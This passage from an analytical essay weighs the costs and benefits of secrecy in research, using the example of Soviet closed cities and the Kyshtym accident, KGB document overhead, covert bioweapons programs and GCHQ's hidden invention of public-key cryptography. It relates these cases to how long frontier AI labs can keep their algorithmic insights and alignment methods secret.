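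A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways to obtain them. The experts consulted for the report rated human methods, such as recruiting an insider or exploiting a careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. These ideas are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that obtained a year's worth of these improvements could do the same work with about a third of the computing power.

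The RAND researchers recommend compartments as the main defense, which would bring back the problems Groves had. They expect the two highest of their five security levels to change how a company works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to reduce productivity more when they protect ideas than when they protect weights, since a company can lock up a file without stopping its researchers from talking.

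AI companies have been much more relaxed than that. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* that a spy could pick up key methods at San Francisco parties or through office windows. He predicted that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within one to two years. This forecast is hard to check, because a company still has its idea after someone steals it. Ideas also spread when people change jobs. In an internal Google memo that leaked in 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the writer said Google should assume that its competitors knew everything it knew, because its researchers kept leaving to join them.

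### How fast rivals catch up

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models in the first five months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

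*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November 2026 and the strongest open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

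How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A few months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and got a figure near the top of the 4-to-7-month range, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

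A lag in test scores can understate how long a secret lasts, because it is measured from a model's release, which may come long after the company's researchers found the method. For example, OpenAI's o1 learned to reason at length before answering. Buck and Anders calculate in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, which was 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's measure. In total, about fourteen months passed between OpenAI's private result and a public equivalent.

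For capabilities, then, secrecy seems to delay rivals by a few months to a little over a year (*d*). That is close to the task force's advice for vital secrets, though the AI figures also include the time rivals need to train a model. With *d* this small, even a modest slowdown in the company's own research (*c*) could cancel the gain.

Rivals can also match a model without learning how its maker built it. One way is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of making distillation the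 core of their development strategy.

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that several other factors were at least as important as the copying, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other kinds of theft. The agencies and Anthropic give good reason to think that the copying was extensive, but not that these companies would have been far behind without it. Toner's view fits better with the atomic case, where Soviet physicists could use stolen designs because they were already very good.

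Buck and Anders point out that distillation also makes rivals' methods look more advanced than they are when judged by test scores. A company's training methods may therefore stay secret after its lead in performance is gone. When a company sells access to its model, anyone who pays can see what the model can do, but not how it was trained.

Buck guesses that joining a frontier lab would currently teach him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future, and says the lab employees he has asked mostly agree. But he thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies do alignment training, what problems come up and how they deal with them. Very little is public about character training, for example, which shapes a model's personality and values. Customers can't tell from a model's behavior how the company trained it or what went wrong. Buck also expects insiders' advantage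 to grow if one company uses AI to speed up its own research and gets far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models promptly.

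## What did the Soviet closed cities achieve, and at what cost?

Soviet scientists turned the stolen bomb design into a working weapon in a closed city, a whole town behind a security fence. Visitors needed a permit and had to show their papers at a checkpoint. New residents needed clearance from the state security police, later called the KGB, and foreigners could not enter. Residents had to keep secret where they lived, and some closed cities appeared only on classified maps. In return, the government gave residents better apartments, fuller shops and more cultural life than other towns had, as Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2020) explain in *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, an economic study of Soviet research towns.

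Scientists designed nuclear weapons in two of these cities, Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk). In 1946 the government set up a design bureau called KB-11 in Sarov, an old monastery town about 80 kilometers from Arzamas. Officials took Sarov off the maps and gave it a series of code names, the best known of which was Arzamas-16. Chelyabinsk-70, on the eastern side of the Urals, dates from 1955. Russia's 2010 census counted about 92,000 people in Sarov and 49,000 in Snezhinsk.

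The government built Snezhinsk partly so that weapons work could continue if an enemy destroyed Sarov, and partly to give Sarov a competitor. The United States had similarly opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. A rival laboratory provides critics who have clearance, understand the work and have a motive to find mistakes in it. But this requires enough experts to staff two laboratories, which a small private group doesn't have.

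### Life at the Installation

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, later the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, had twice refused offers that would have taken him away from theoretical physics. In 1948 the government put him in a group designing a hydrogen bomb, and this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent," he wrote in memoirs quoted in *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, part of sakharov.space's online biography. In 1950 he moved to Sarov, which the physicists called the Installation. He could not refuse the move because the offer came from Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the atomic project.

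Sakharov received an enormous salary and half of a comfortable cottage. Prisoners had built the roads, the plants and the scientists' housing, and until 1953 his family lived close to a labor camp. Every morning lines of prisoners and guard dogs passed his curtained windows. He described the Installation as a symbiosis of an ultramodern research institute and a large camp.

The state also replaced the public rewards of science with private ones. In 1953 Sakharov received a doctorate for his secret work without defending a dissertation. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32, and he received a Stalin Prize by secret resolution, which came with money, a car and a country house. A frontier lab could match the pay, but it could not conscript researchers.

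Useful physicists also had some political protection. Sakharov told a KGB general that he would not join the Communist Party because some of its past actions seemed wrong to him, and he kept his job. In December 1952 he and ten other physicists wrote to Beria about a newspaper article attacking Einstein's theories. They feared a purge like the one that had wrecked Soviet genetics, and pointed out that atomic technology rested on relativity and quantum theory. The geneticists had nothing comparable to the bomb to appeal to. The physicists were not purged. The website sakharov.space credits the letter, but Stalin's death three months later may have mattered more.

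Secrecy also held back work unrelated to bombs. In 1950 Sakharov and his former supervisor, Igor Tamm, began working out how a magnetic field could hold the hot gas in a fusion reactor, which might one day generate electricity. The government funded a research program in May 1951, but the theory Sakharov and Tamm wrote that year appeared in print only in 1958. American and British scientists were meanwhile working on the same problem in secret. Soviet mathematicians outside the weapons program were also isolated from foreign colleagues, although travel bans and censorship caused much of this isolation.

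### How original were the bombs?

The first Soviet-designed bomb came in 1951, two years after the Soviet copy of the American one. Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of Arzamas-16 from 1946 to 1992, objected when former intelligence officers began to claim most of the credit for the 1949 bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) insisted that physicists had made it. According to a companion piece, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to the nuclear research Soviet physicists had done before 1941. Khariton was defending his life's work, but he had a good case, because the stolen design still required a lot of checking and building.

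The hydrogen bomb is a better test of what closed-city scientists could do by themselves. Sakharov proposed his first design in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested it in August 1953. It had a yield of about 400 kilotons and was small enough for an airplane to carry. The United States had set off a far larger device nine months earlier, but it was an experimental device too bulky to use as a weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Sakharov's device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion supplied at most a fifth of its power.

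The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the counterpart of the Teller-Ulam design, on 22 November 1955. In *The Race Accelerates* (1996), German Goncharov, a physicist at Arzamas-16, shows that the work leading to it was much less efficient than its success suggests. A government resolution of February 1950 called for a test of Sakharov's first design in June 1952, but the scientists missed that date by fourteen months. Another group had been studying the hydrogen bomb problem since 1946, and its favored design, known as the Tube, could not work. Groups at five institutes contributed to the calculations that ruled it out, and Arzamas-16 dropped it in December 1953. American scientists had given up on a similar design by 1951, but Soviet scientists did not know this. American secrecy therefore delayed Soviet work, as it was intended to do.

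They lost more time through a mistake of their own. After the 1953 test, Sakharov rashly promised a bigger version of his design, and in November the government ordered its development. The scientists soon realized that the idea held little promise, but the order stayed in force and distracted the theorists until July 1955, when the government postponed the test for good. A researcher in an open field can drop an idea as soon as he stops believing in it, but these scientists had only one customer, the government, which had already ordered the work. I think central planning was at least as much to blame as secrecy, but a secret government AI project would also have only one customer.

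In March 1954 the United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb. Reports of the explosion gave Soviet scientists the decisive hint, convincing them that an efficient design existed. They concluded by elimination that it had to have two stages, and found the central idea within weeks, about three years after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found it in the United States. The commission that reviewed the finished design in June 1955 was not very independent, because it included Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, two of the main designers. Still, the Soviet test result came within about 10 percent of the prediction.

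A 2008 book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked on American nuclear weapons, claimed that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the central idea for their hydrogen bomb. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). The work in spring 1954 moved too fast for anyone to write reports establishing who thought of what, so there is little documentary evidence. But in January 1954 Sakharov and Zeldovich sent Khariton a proposal for a two-stage bomb that still lacked the central idea. It's hard to see why they would have done that, after years on the Tube, if intelligence officers had already given them the answer. A spy could have delivered it that spring, but nobody has produced good evidence that one did.

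Judging by the dates alone, Arzamas-16 took about three years to rediscover one of the best-guarded secrets in the United States. Its physicists were excellent, had unlimited official support and knew that the Americans had already succeeded.

### The accident at Kyshtym

The Soviet Union made plutonium at the Mayak plant in another closed city, now called Ozyorsk, near Snezhinsk. From 1949 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, and villagers downstream drank the water. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling failed. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it spread a radioactive cloud over roughly 20,000 square kilometers, where about 270,000 people lived.

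Officials evacuated about 1,000 people from the nearest villages within roughly ten days, and some 10,000 in all over the next two years, without telling them the real reason. A regional newspaper explained the strange glow in the sky as the northern lights. Secrecy kept Ozyorsk off maps, so the disaster took its name from Kyshtym, the nearest town that appeared on them.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then went through Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had been publishing studies of radioactive lakes, plants and animals without saying where the radioactivity came from. The species, the dates and the size of the contaminated area pointed to a large accident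 in the Urals. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. The CIA had received reports of an accident years before Medvedev's article but had not published them.

The 32 years of silence did little for Soviet security, since the main foreign adversary already knew roughly what had happened. The silence mostly protected the government from its own citizens. People in the contaminated area could not judge the risk for themselves, and engineers who stored similar waste elsewhere could not learn from the failure. The same secrecy later kept reactor operators from learning about the design flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster.

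Secrecy did not cause the tank explosion, and open societies also have accidents. Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant. The British government withheld the full inquiry report for thirty years, but it told the public about the fire within days and banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, because the plant appeared on maps and its neighbors could ask questions.

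### The price of keeping track of secrets

Secrecy also imposed a daily burden, less dramatic than an accident, which the economic historian Mark Harrison found a way to estimate. Every important Soviet organization had a department for secret papers, where clerks recorded each classified document when it was created, each time it changed hands, and when it was burned or archived. Harrison compares this to a tax on every transaction that raised no revenue because collecting it used up all the proceeds.

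Keeping track of secret documents also created more secret documents. The registers, receipts and inspection reports were themselves secret, so clerks had to record them in new registers, which then had to be registered too. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, measured this burden in the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, which has an unusually detailed catalog. He sorted the management files by keywords in their descriptions. Of 1,003 files opened between 1954 and 1982, 34 percent were about keeping track of secret paperwork. The next largest subject, ordinary police work, accounted for 20 percent. In 1973, the agency's offices handled 1.3 million secret items, or about a thousand for each employee.

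For comparison, London's Metropolitan Police spent about 5 percent of its budget on paperwork in the mid-2000s, and the American government's spending on protecting classified information in 2010 equaled about 3 percent of staff costs in the departments concerned. Neither figure is closely comparable to the Lithuanian one, because both measure money decades later, while Harrison counted files. He acknowledges this and warns that the KGB may have been more secretive than, say, a ministry of light industry. The Lithuanian figure could also be too low, because officials seem to have burned most of the registers. In *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), Harrison repeats the figure as "at least one third" for this archive and calls for more research before anyone applies it to the whole Soviet state.

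A third of the files does not mean a third of the working time, and none of this was research, so I would conclude only that the overhead can become very large when nobody is allowed to ask whether a document needs to be secret. The system still lost documents. Thirty-three papers that Soviet planning officials had listed as destroyed turned up in 1949 in the home of a man from the secret department.

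Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023) argues that a little secrecy helps a government act effectively but that the Soviet Union went far beyond that. After Stalin raised the penalties for careless disclosure in 1947, officials became so afraid of breaking the rules that ordinary business slowed at every level. Reviewing the book, Anders Åslund (2023) accepts most of this but doubts that even a little secrecy helps, because the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the eighteenth century and are very well governed. This objection seems too strong, because Nordic governments also keep military secrets.

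The most worrying harm described in the book is that even top Soviet leaders lacked basic information about the country's finances. By Leonid Brezhnev's time, in the 1960s and 1970s, most members of the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, could not see the defense budget. Mikhail Gorbachev later complained that when he was second in the Party, his friend Yuri Andropov, then its leader, would not show him the real economic figures. These men were supposed to decide how much the country could afford to spend on weapons. The officials overseeing a closed AI project could easily end up knowing as little about its safety.

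Vetting may also have kept able people out of jobs. Soviet Lithuania refused about 7 percent of clearances in 1973 and again in 1981, according to figures Harrison cites, and a refusal blocked a person's career. Harrison and Zaksauskienė cautiously suggest in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* that the KGB's control of hiring may have selected against talent.

### Skill that does not travel

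Weapons scientists in a closed city could at least talk to nearby colleagues. This is harder in a covert program, which hides its existence. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept developing them, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Because the work was illegal, managers had to hide its purpose even from many of their own staff, telling them they were working on vaccines or defense.

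Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, compared this program with the American one and with smaller efforts in South Africa and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives. She found that these programs rarely produced the expected results, regardless of spending. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends on practical skills that people learn from experienced colleagues and can't get from reports alone.

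The book therefore judges a program by how well it creates knowledge and passes it on, and covertness harms both. Managers who fear discovery separate teams, restrict travel and discourage questions, which stops people from learning from each other. An earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), found the same constraints in small programs as in large ones. A small group has fewer skilled people to learn from, even if fitting everyone in one room may help them share what they know, and if it is hiding, it can't easily find more.

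The American program was secret but legal until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and in her account it struggled too, so covertness cannot be the whole explanation. Biology may be an extreme case of a field that relies on hands-on knowledge, whereas a mathematician can learn a good deal from a written proof. Alignment research is somewhere in between. Much of it consists of training and testing models, where small practical choices can decide whether an experiment works, and people learn many of those choices from colleagues.

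### When the money stopped

The closed cities depended almost completely on the Soviet state, which collapsed in 1991. Russian spending on research and development fell from about 2 percent of national income in 1990 to 0.74 percent in 1992, while national income was shrinking fast. About half of all research jobs disappeared during the transition. Scientists had earned 10 to 20 percent more than the average Soviet worker, but by 1992 they earned about 65 percent of the average Russian wage. Many went months without pay or received part of their wages in goods.

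In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, shot himself. His staff had gone unpaid for months. Western governments feared that hungry weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to other countries, and from 1994 an international center in Moscow paid thousands of them to do civilian research. Secrecy had made it harder for these scientists to find other jobs, because they could not show outsiders their best work. Snezhinsk is still a closed city.

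Schweiger and colleagues used the Soviet collapse to study the lasting effects of decades of concentrated research. They identified 95 "science cities", middle-sized towns that the Soviet government had created or built up for research, mostly military. Some of these were closed cities. After excluding towns they could not study separately, they had 84 municipalities with at least one science city.

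They then matched each one with an ordinary municipality that had resembled it around the time the government chose the site, based on location, climate, past population, nearby defense factories, universities, distance from railways and other characteristics. This gave them 79 science-city municipalities and 61 comparison municipalities, some of which they matched more than once. The method assumes that, among similar places, the final choice had nothing to do with a town's economic prospects. That is plausible. When the economists asked Harrison how Soviet leaders picked among suitable sites, he guessed that they did it more or less at random.

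In 2010, nearly twenty years after the Soviet collapse, the share of residents with a university degree was 4 to 5 percentage points higher in the science cities. Each city also produced about eight or nine more European patent applications between 2006 and 2015, with credit for joint applications divided among the inventors. Wages were higher by roughly $250 a month in high-skilled jobs and $100 to $120 in low-skilled ones, according to CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a summary of the final results by the same economists.

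Among people born after 1965, the gap in university degrees was still about 3 percentage points, so aging Soviet scientists who had never moved away don't fully explain the advantage. Renewed state support explains part of the patent advantage. Russia began to fund 14 of the cities again in the 2000s, and excluding them reduces the patent advantage by about 60 percent but the education gap only slightly.

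The study can't show that closed research works, because the Soviet government gave the science cities money, good housing and hand-picked scientists all at once, and any of these could explain why they did well later. Only about a fifth of the 84 municipalities were closed. The economists also compared closed science cities only with other closed towns, mostly places with military bases, so any effect of closure cancels out. Five closed science cities had no suitable match and were left out of the comparison, and Russia does not publish wage data for closed cities.

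The study tests the effect of secrecy only indirectly, by comparing types of science city. Those that had worked on nuclear weapons, aircraft or rockets were presumably under the tightest secrecy. Their advantage in patents over their matched towns was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other science cities. With so few cities, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the patents date from long after the Soviet Union collapsed.

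## What did GCHQ gain and lose by hiding public-key cryptography?

Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of the British agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and secure websites now depend on them. GCHQ hid its discovery until December 1997. Both groups left dated papers, which allow a rare comparison of secret and open research on the same problem.

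### Delivering the keys

Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient of a coded message both needed the same key, a piece of secret information that unscrambles it. Somebody had to deliver the key before they could communicate. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases. The British armed forces had to deliver, store and destroy keys for a growing number of radios. Clifford Cocks, one of the three inventors, says in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the rising cost of managing keys was the reason for the research.

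In 1969 the problem went to James Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's information-security arm, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG). Like everyone else, he assumed that secure communication required a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a 1944 Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. The report, whose author is unknown, proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient would know what he had added and could subtract it. The caller needed no secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

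Ellis wondered in bed one night whether this could work for ordinary coded messages, and within minutes he proved that it was possible in theory.

### Three enormous tables

*The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) treats a cipher machine as a lookup table that lists an output for every input. Ellis's system has three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and the eavesdropper may have copies of all three.

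1. The recipient picks a random number *k*, keeps it secret, looks it up in M1 and openly sends the result, *x*.
2. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* together in M2 and openly sends the result, *z*.
3. The recipient looks up *z* and *k* together in M3 and finds *p*.

The designer fills M1 with numbers in random order, does the same for each column of M2, and then constructs M3 so that the last step always returns the message. An eavesdropper who knows *x* and *z* could search column *x* of M2 until he found *z*. But if messages are 100 bits long, the column has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or more than 10³⁰. Searching M1 for *k* would take just as long if the keys are also 100 bits long.

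Nobody could build these tables, since M2 alone would have 2²⁰⁰ entries. Ellis said he had shown only that such a system was theoretically possible. A practical system needed formulas that behaved like the tables, and he hoped his report would prompt people with the right skills to find some. Very few people with those skills were allowed to read it. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, a set of slides by Cocks (2008), reports that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think how to do it. Mathematicians and engineers at GCHQ studied the problem for three years without useful results.

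### Cocks's scheme

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, after starting a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later, his mentor mentioned Ellis's idea to him as a curiosity. He worked out how to implement it that day in no more than half an hour, by his own account in Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, an excerpt from *The Code Book*. He needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to reverse, and he knew one from number theory. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring the product to recover them is very hard.

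*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the whole method in about a page. Below, "mod 77" means the remainder after dividing by 77.

1. The recipient picks two secret primes, *P* and *Q*, and openly sends their product, *N*. *P* must not divide *Q* − 1, and *Q* must not divide *P* − 1.
2. The sender writes the message as a number *C* between 0 and *N*, raises it to the power *N*, and sends the remainder mod *N*. Call this *D*.
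3. The recipient finds a number *P*′ for which *P* × *P*′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *Q* − 1, and a number *Q*′ for which *Q* × *Q*′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *P* − 1. Raising *D* to the power *P*′ gives the message mod *Q*, and raising it to the power *Q*′ gives the message mod *P*. Together these determine *C*.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *N* is 77, and the message is 2. The sender computes 2⁷⁷ mod 77, which is 18. The recipient uses *P*′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10, and *Q*′ = 5, because 11 × 5 = 55 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. The recipient then computes 18³ mod 11 and 18⁵ mod 7, which are both 2. Only one number below 77 leaves remainder 2 when divided by either 11 or 7, and that is 2, so the recipient has recovered the message.

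The method works because of a theorem of Fermat's. Raising a number to the 11th power does not change it mod 11, so raising it to the 77th power has the same effect as raising it to the 7th. Powers mod 11 repeat every 10 steps, so raising the result to the power 3 gives the 21st power, which equals the original number mod 11. An eavesdropper sees 77 and 18, but needs the primes to work out the exponents 3 and 5. Anyone can factor 77, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

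Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the more general version, now called RSA, in April 1977. The recipient chooses the power *e* that the sender uses, and decrypts with another power *d*, where *d* × *e* leaves remainder 1 when divided by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1). If *P* is 7 and *Q* is 11, that product is 60, so *e* could be 7 and *d* could be 43. The message 2 is then encrypted as 2⁷ mod 77 = 51, and decrypted as 51⁴³ mod 77 = 2. Cocks's scheme is the special case in which *e* equals *N*. A small *e* makes encryption faster, but Ellis reasonably calls the differences superficial.

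### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, did not believe the idea could be right. He spent an evening looking for the flaw and instead found another method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a method that works like sending a message in a box with room for two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. In the actual method, the locks are powers, which the two people can apply and undo in any order. The drawback is that each message has to travel between them three times.

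Cocks dates Williamson's simpler method to the autumn of 1974, but Williamson wrote it up only on 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. Two people start from a public number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. Each raises the number he receives to his own secret power, so both get *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as the key for an ordinary cipher.

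For example, if *x* is 2, the modulus is 11, *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, they send each other 8 and 5. Then 5³ mod 11 and 8⁴ mod 11 are both 4, which is their shared secret. With large numbers, an eavesdropper would find it very hard to work out *a* or *b*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same method in November 1976, and it is now named after them.

### The timetable of rediscovery

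| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 (idea from autumn 1974) | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months (about 2 years from the idea) |
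| Digital signatures | Absent from the released papers | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | None known |
| Knapsack encryption | Not anticipated, according to Ellis | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a workable scheme. Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 without a way to make it work. They published a working method five months later, and the MIT group had RSA five months after that. These dates make the academics look slightly faster than they were, because Diffie and Hellman had been working on the problem for some time and had a draft of the first paper by January. But the comparison still suggests that secrecy slowed GCHQ down. A young number theorist could solve Ellis's problem in half an hour, but Ellis had to wait until GCHQ hired one and told them about it.

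People at GCHQ could read the academics' papers, but they misjudged how close the academics were to a working scheme. Ellis said of the first paper, "They are where I started in 1969". According to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article from the NSA's history center, Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make the scheme practical. They found a way about a month later. On 15 October, Andrew Arenth of the NSA, which knew about the British work, recorded in a memo that non-secret encryption was no longer secret.

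The memo is also good evidence that the British papers are genuine. GCHQ at first released only retyped texts, and the journalist Duncan Campbell reported historians' complaints that GCHQ could have altered them. But Arenth cited Williamson's 1974 paper in 1976. Diffie, who had the most to lose, also accepted the British claim, writing in *Of riddles wrapped in Enigmas* (1999) that the British "started earlier, ended later", and found slightly different things.

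### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ had a good practical reason to wait, because computers were too slow. Its engineers studied how to build the schemes and preferred Williamson's, but he estimated in 1976 that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Special hardware would have been faster but expensive, and the aim was to save money, as Cocks points out in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. He thinks GCHQ was right to wait at the time. Developments outside GCHQ support him, since experimental hardware appeared only around 1980 and commercial products around 1985.

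The other obstacle was doubt about the mathematics. Williamson admitted in his 1976 note that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he could not prove his method was secure, even though he knew that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either. He wanted someone who knew more number theory to choose suitable values, and regretted that he lacked the background to follow published work on how much computation a problem requires.

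Campbell argues in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that an academic in Williamson's position could have asked the world's best mathematicians. They could not have given him a proof, but they could have tried to break the method. Cryptographers come to trust a problem after many people have attacked it and failed, as the mathematician Jill Pipher explains in Quanta Magazine's *A Tricky Path to Quantum-Safe Encryption* (2015). GCHQ's small staff could not provide that kind of reassurance.

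Cocks's estimate of his scheme's security shows how much outside attention mattered. In 1973 he assumed that the work needed to factor *N* grows roughly as the fourth root of *N*. For a 155-digit number, that means about 10³⁹ steps, far beyond any computer. Yet according to Diffie, people could factor numbers of that length by 1999. Anyone who used Cocks's formula to choose key sizes would have made their keys much too short.

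GCHQ's job also gave it little reason to think about commerce. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone outside government used cryptography professionally in 1973, and he did not foresee the internet. Schneier (*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, 1998) suggests that soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, because they get their keys through the chain of command. This helps explain why GCHQ saw less value in public-key cryptography than academics did. But Schneier goes too far when he says the British did not see it as a solution to key management, since Ellis began his work to solve that problem.

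When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block it. His managers overruled him. Singh reports that they regretted this by the early 1980s, when the commercial value of the idea was becoming obvious.

### What GCHQ missed

The most important idea missing from the British papers is the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. GCHQ did worry about authentication. In Cocks's scheme, an enemy who replaced the recipient's *N* with his own could read the sender's message. Signatures help solve this, because someone the sender already trusts can sign the recipient's key.

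Cocks's scheme could already produce signatures. With the primes 7 and 11, the owner signs the message 2 by decrypting it as if it were a coded message, which gives 74. Anyone can check the signature by computing 74⁷⁷ mod 77, which is 2, but finding 74 requires the primes. Nothing in the released papers suggests that anybody at GCHQ noticed this. One of Cocks's slides, which is very terse, seems to credit Diffie and Hellman's first paper with showing Ellis how to solve the authentication problem.

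Ellis's history is imperfect evidence of what GCHQ knew, because he promised not to mention any technique that was still secret. But digital signatures were public knowledge long before he wrote it in 1987, so he could have claimed them if his colleagues had thought of them first.

Knapsack encryption was a smaller loss. In this scheme, published by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, the sender adds up some of the numbers in a public list, and an eavesdropper has to work out which ones. Ellis says nobody inside GCHQ had anticipated it. Shamir broke it in 1982, about five years after it was first presented, so academics had both invented the scheme and shown that it was insecure.

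Researchers working in the open produced much more in the following years. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to prove that breaking a cipher is as hard as solving a particular mathematical problem. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve methods, which need much shorter keys. Others found ways to attack careless versions of RSA. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that a spy could recover a key by timing how long a computer took to use it, a weakness that checking Cocks's algebra would not have revealed. By then the web browser company Netscape had built public-key cryptography into SSL, its system for secure connections.

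Publication also brought the idea to government engineers who had not heard about it through secret channels. GCHQ had told its intelligence allies, but according to Campbell, a leading American designer of equipment for monitoring arms-control treaties first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. Even Cocks learned of RSA from the magazine. By 1986, monitoring devices around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. Campbell suggests that secrecy had made the world less safe before then, but this is doubtful for most of the 1970s, when the necessary hardware did not exist.

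### What the secrecy protected

GCHQ and its allies had public-key cryptography to themselves for more than six years but did not use it, so their communications became no safer. Secrecy may have helped them eavesdrop by keeping better encryption from foreign governments and companies. In 1979, an NSA mathematician was worrying about the loss of this advantage. But the benefit was probably small before 1976, because slow computers would have held back other countries too.

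After November 1976, the secret was mainly that GCHQ had been first. Managers considered announcing it in 1984, but the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer, made them cautious. They finally agreed to announce it because Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference on 18 December 1997, and would have had to lie if someone asked whether he had invented it. The American cryptographer Matt Blaze had already recommended Ellis's history to a mailing list two days earlier, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997). Ellis had died three weeks before, too early to receive public credit.

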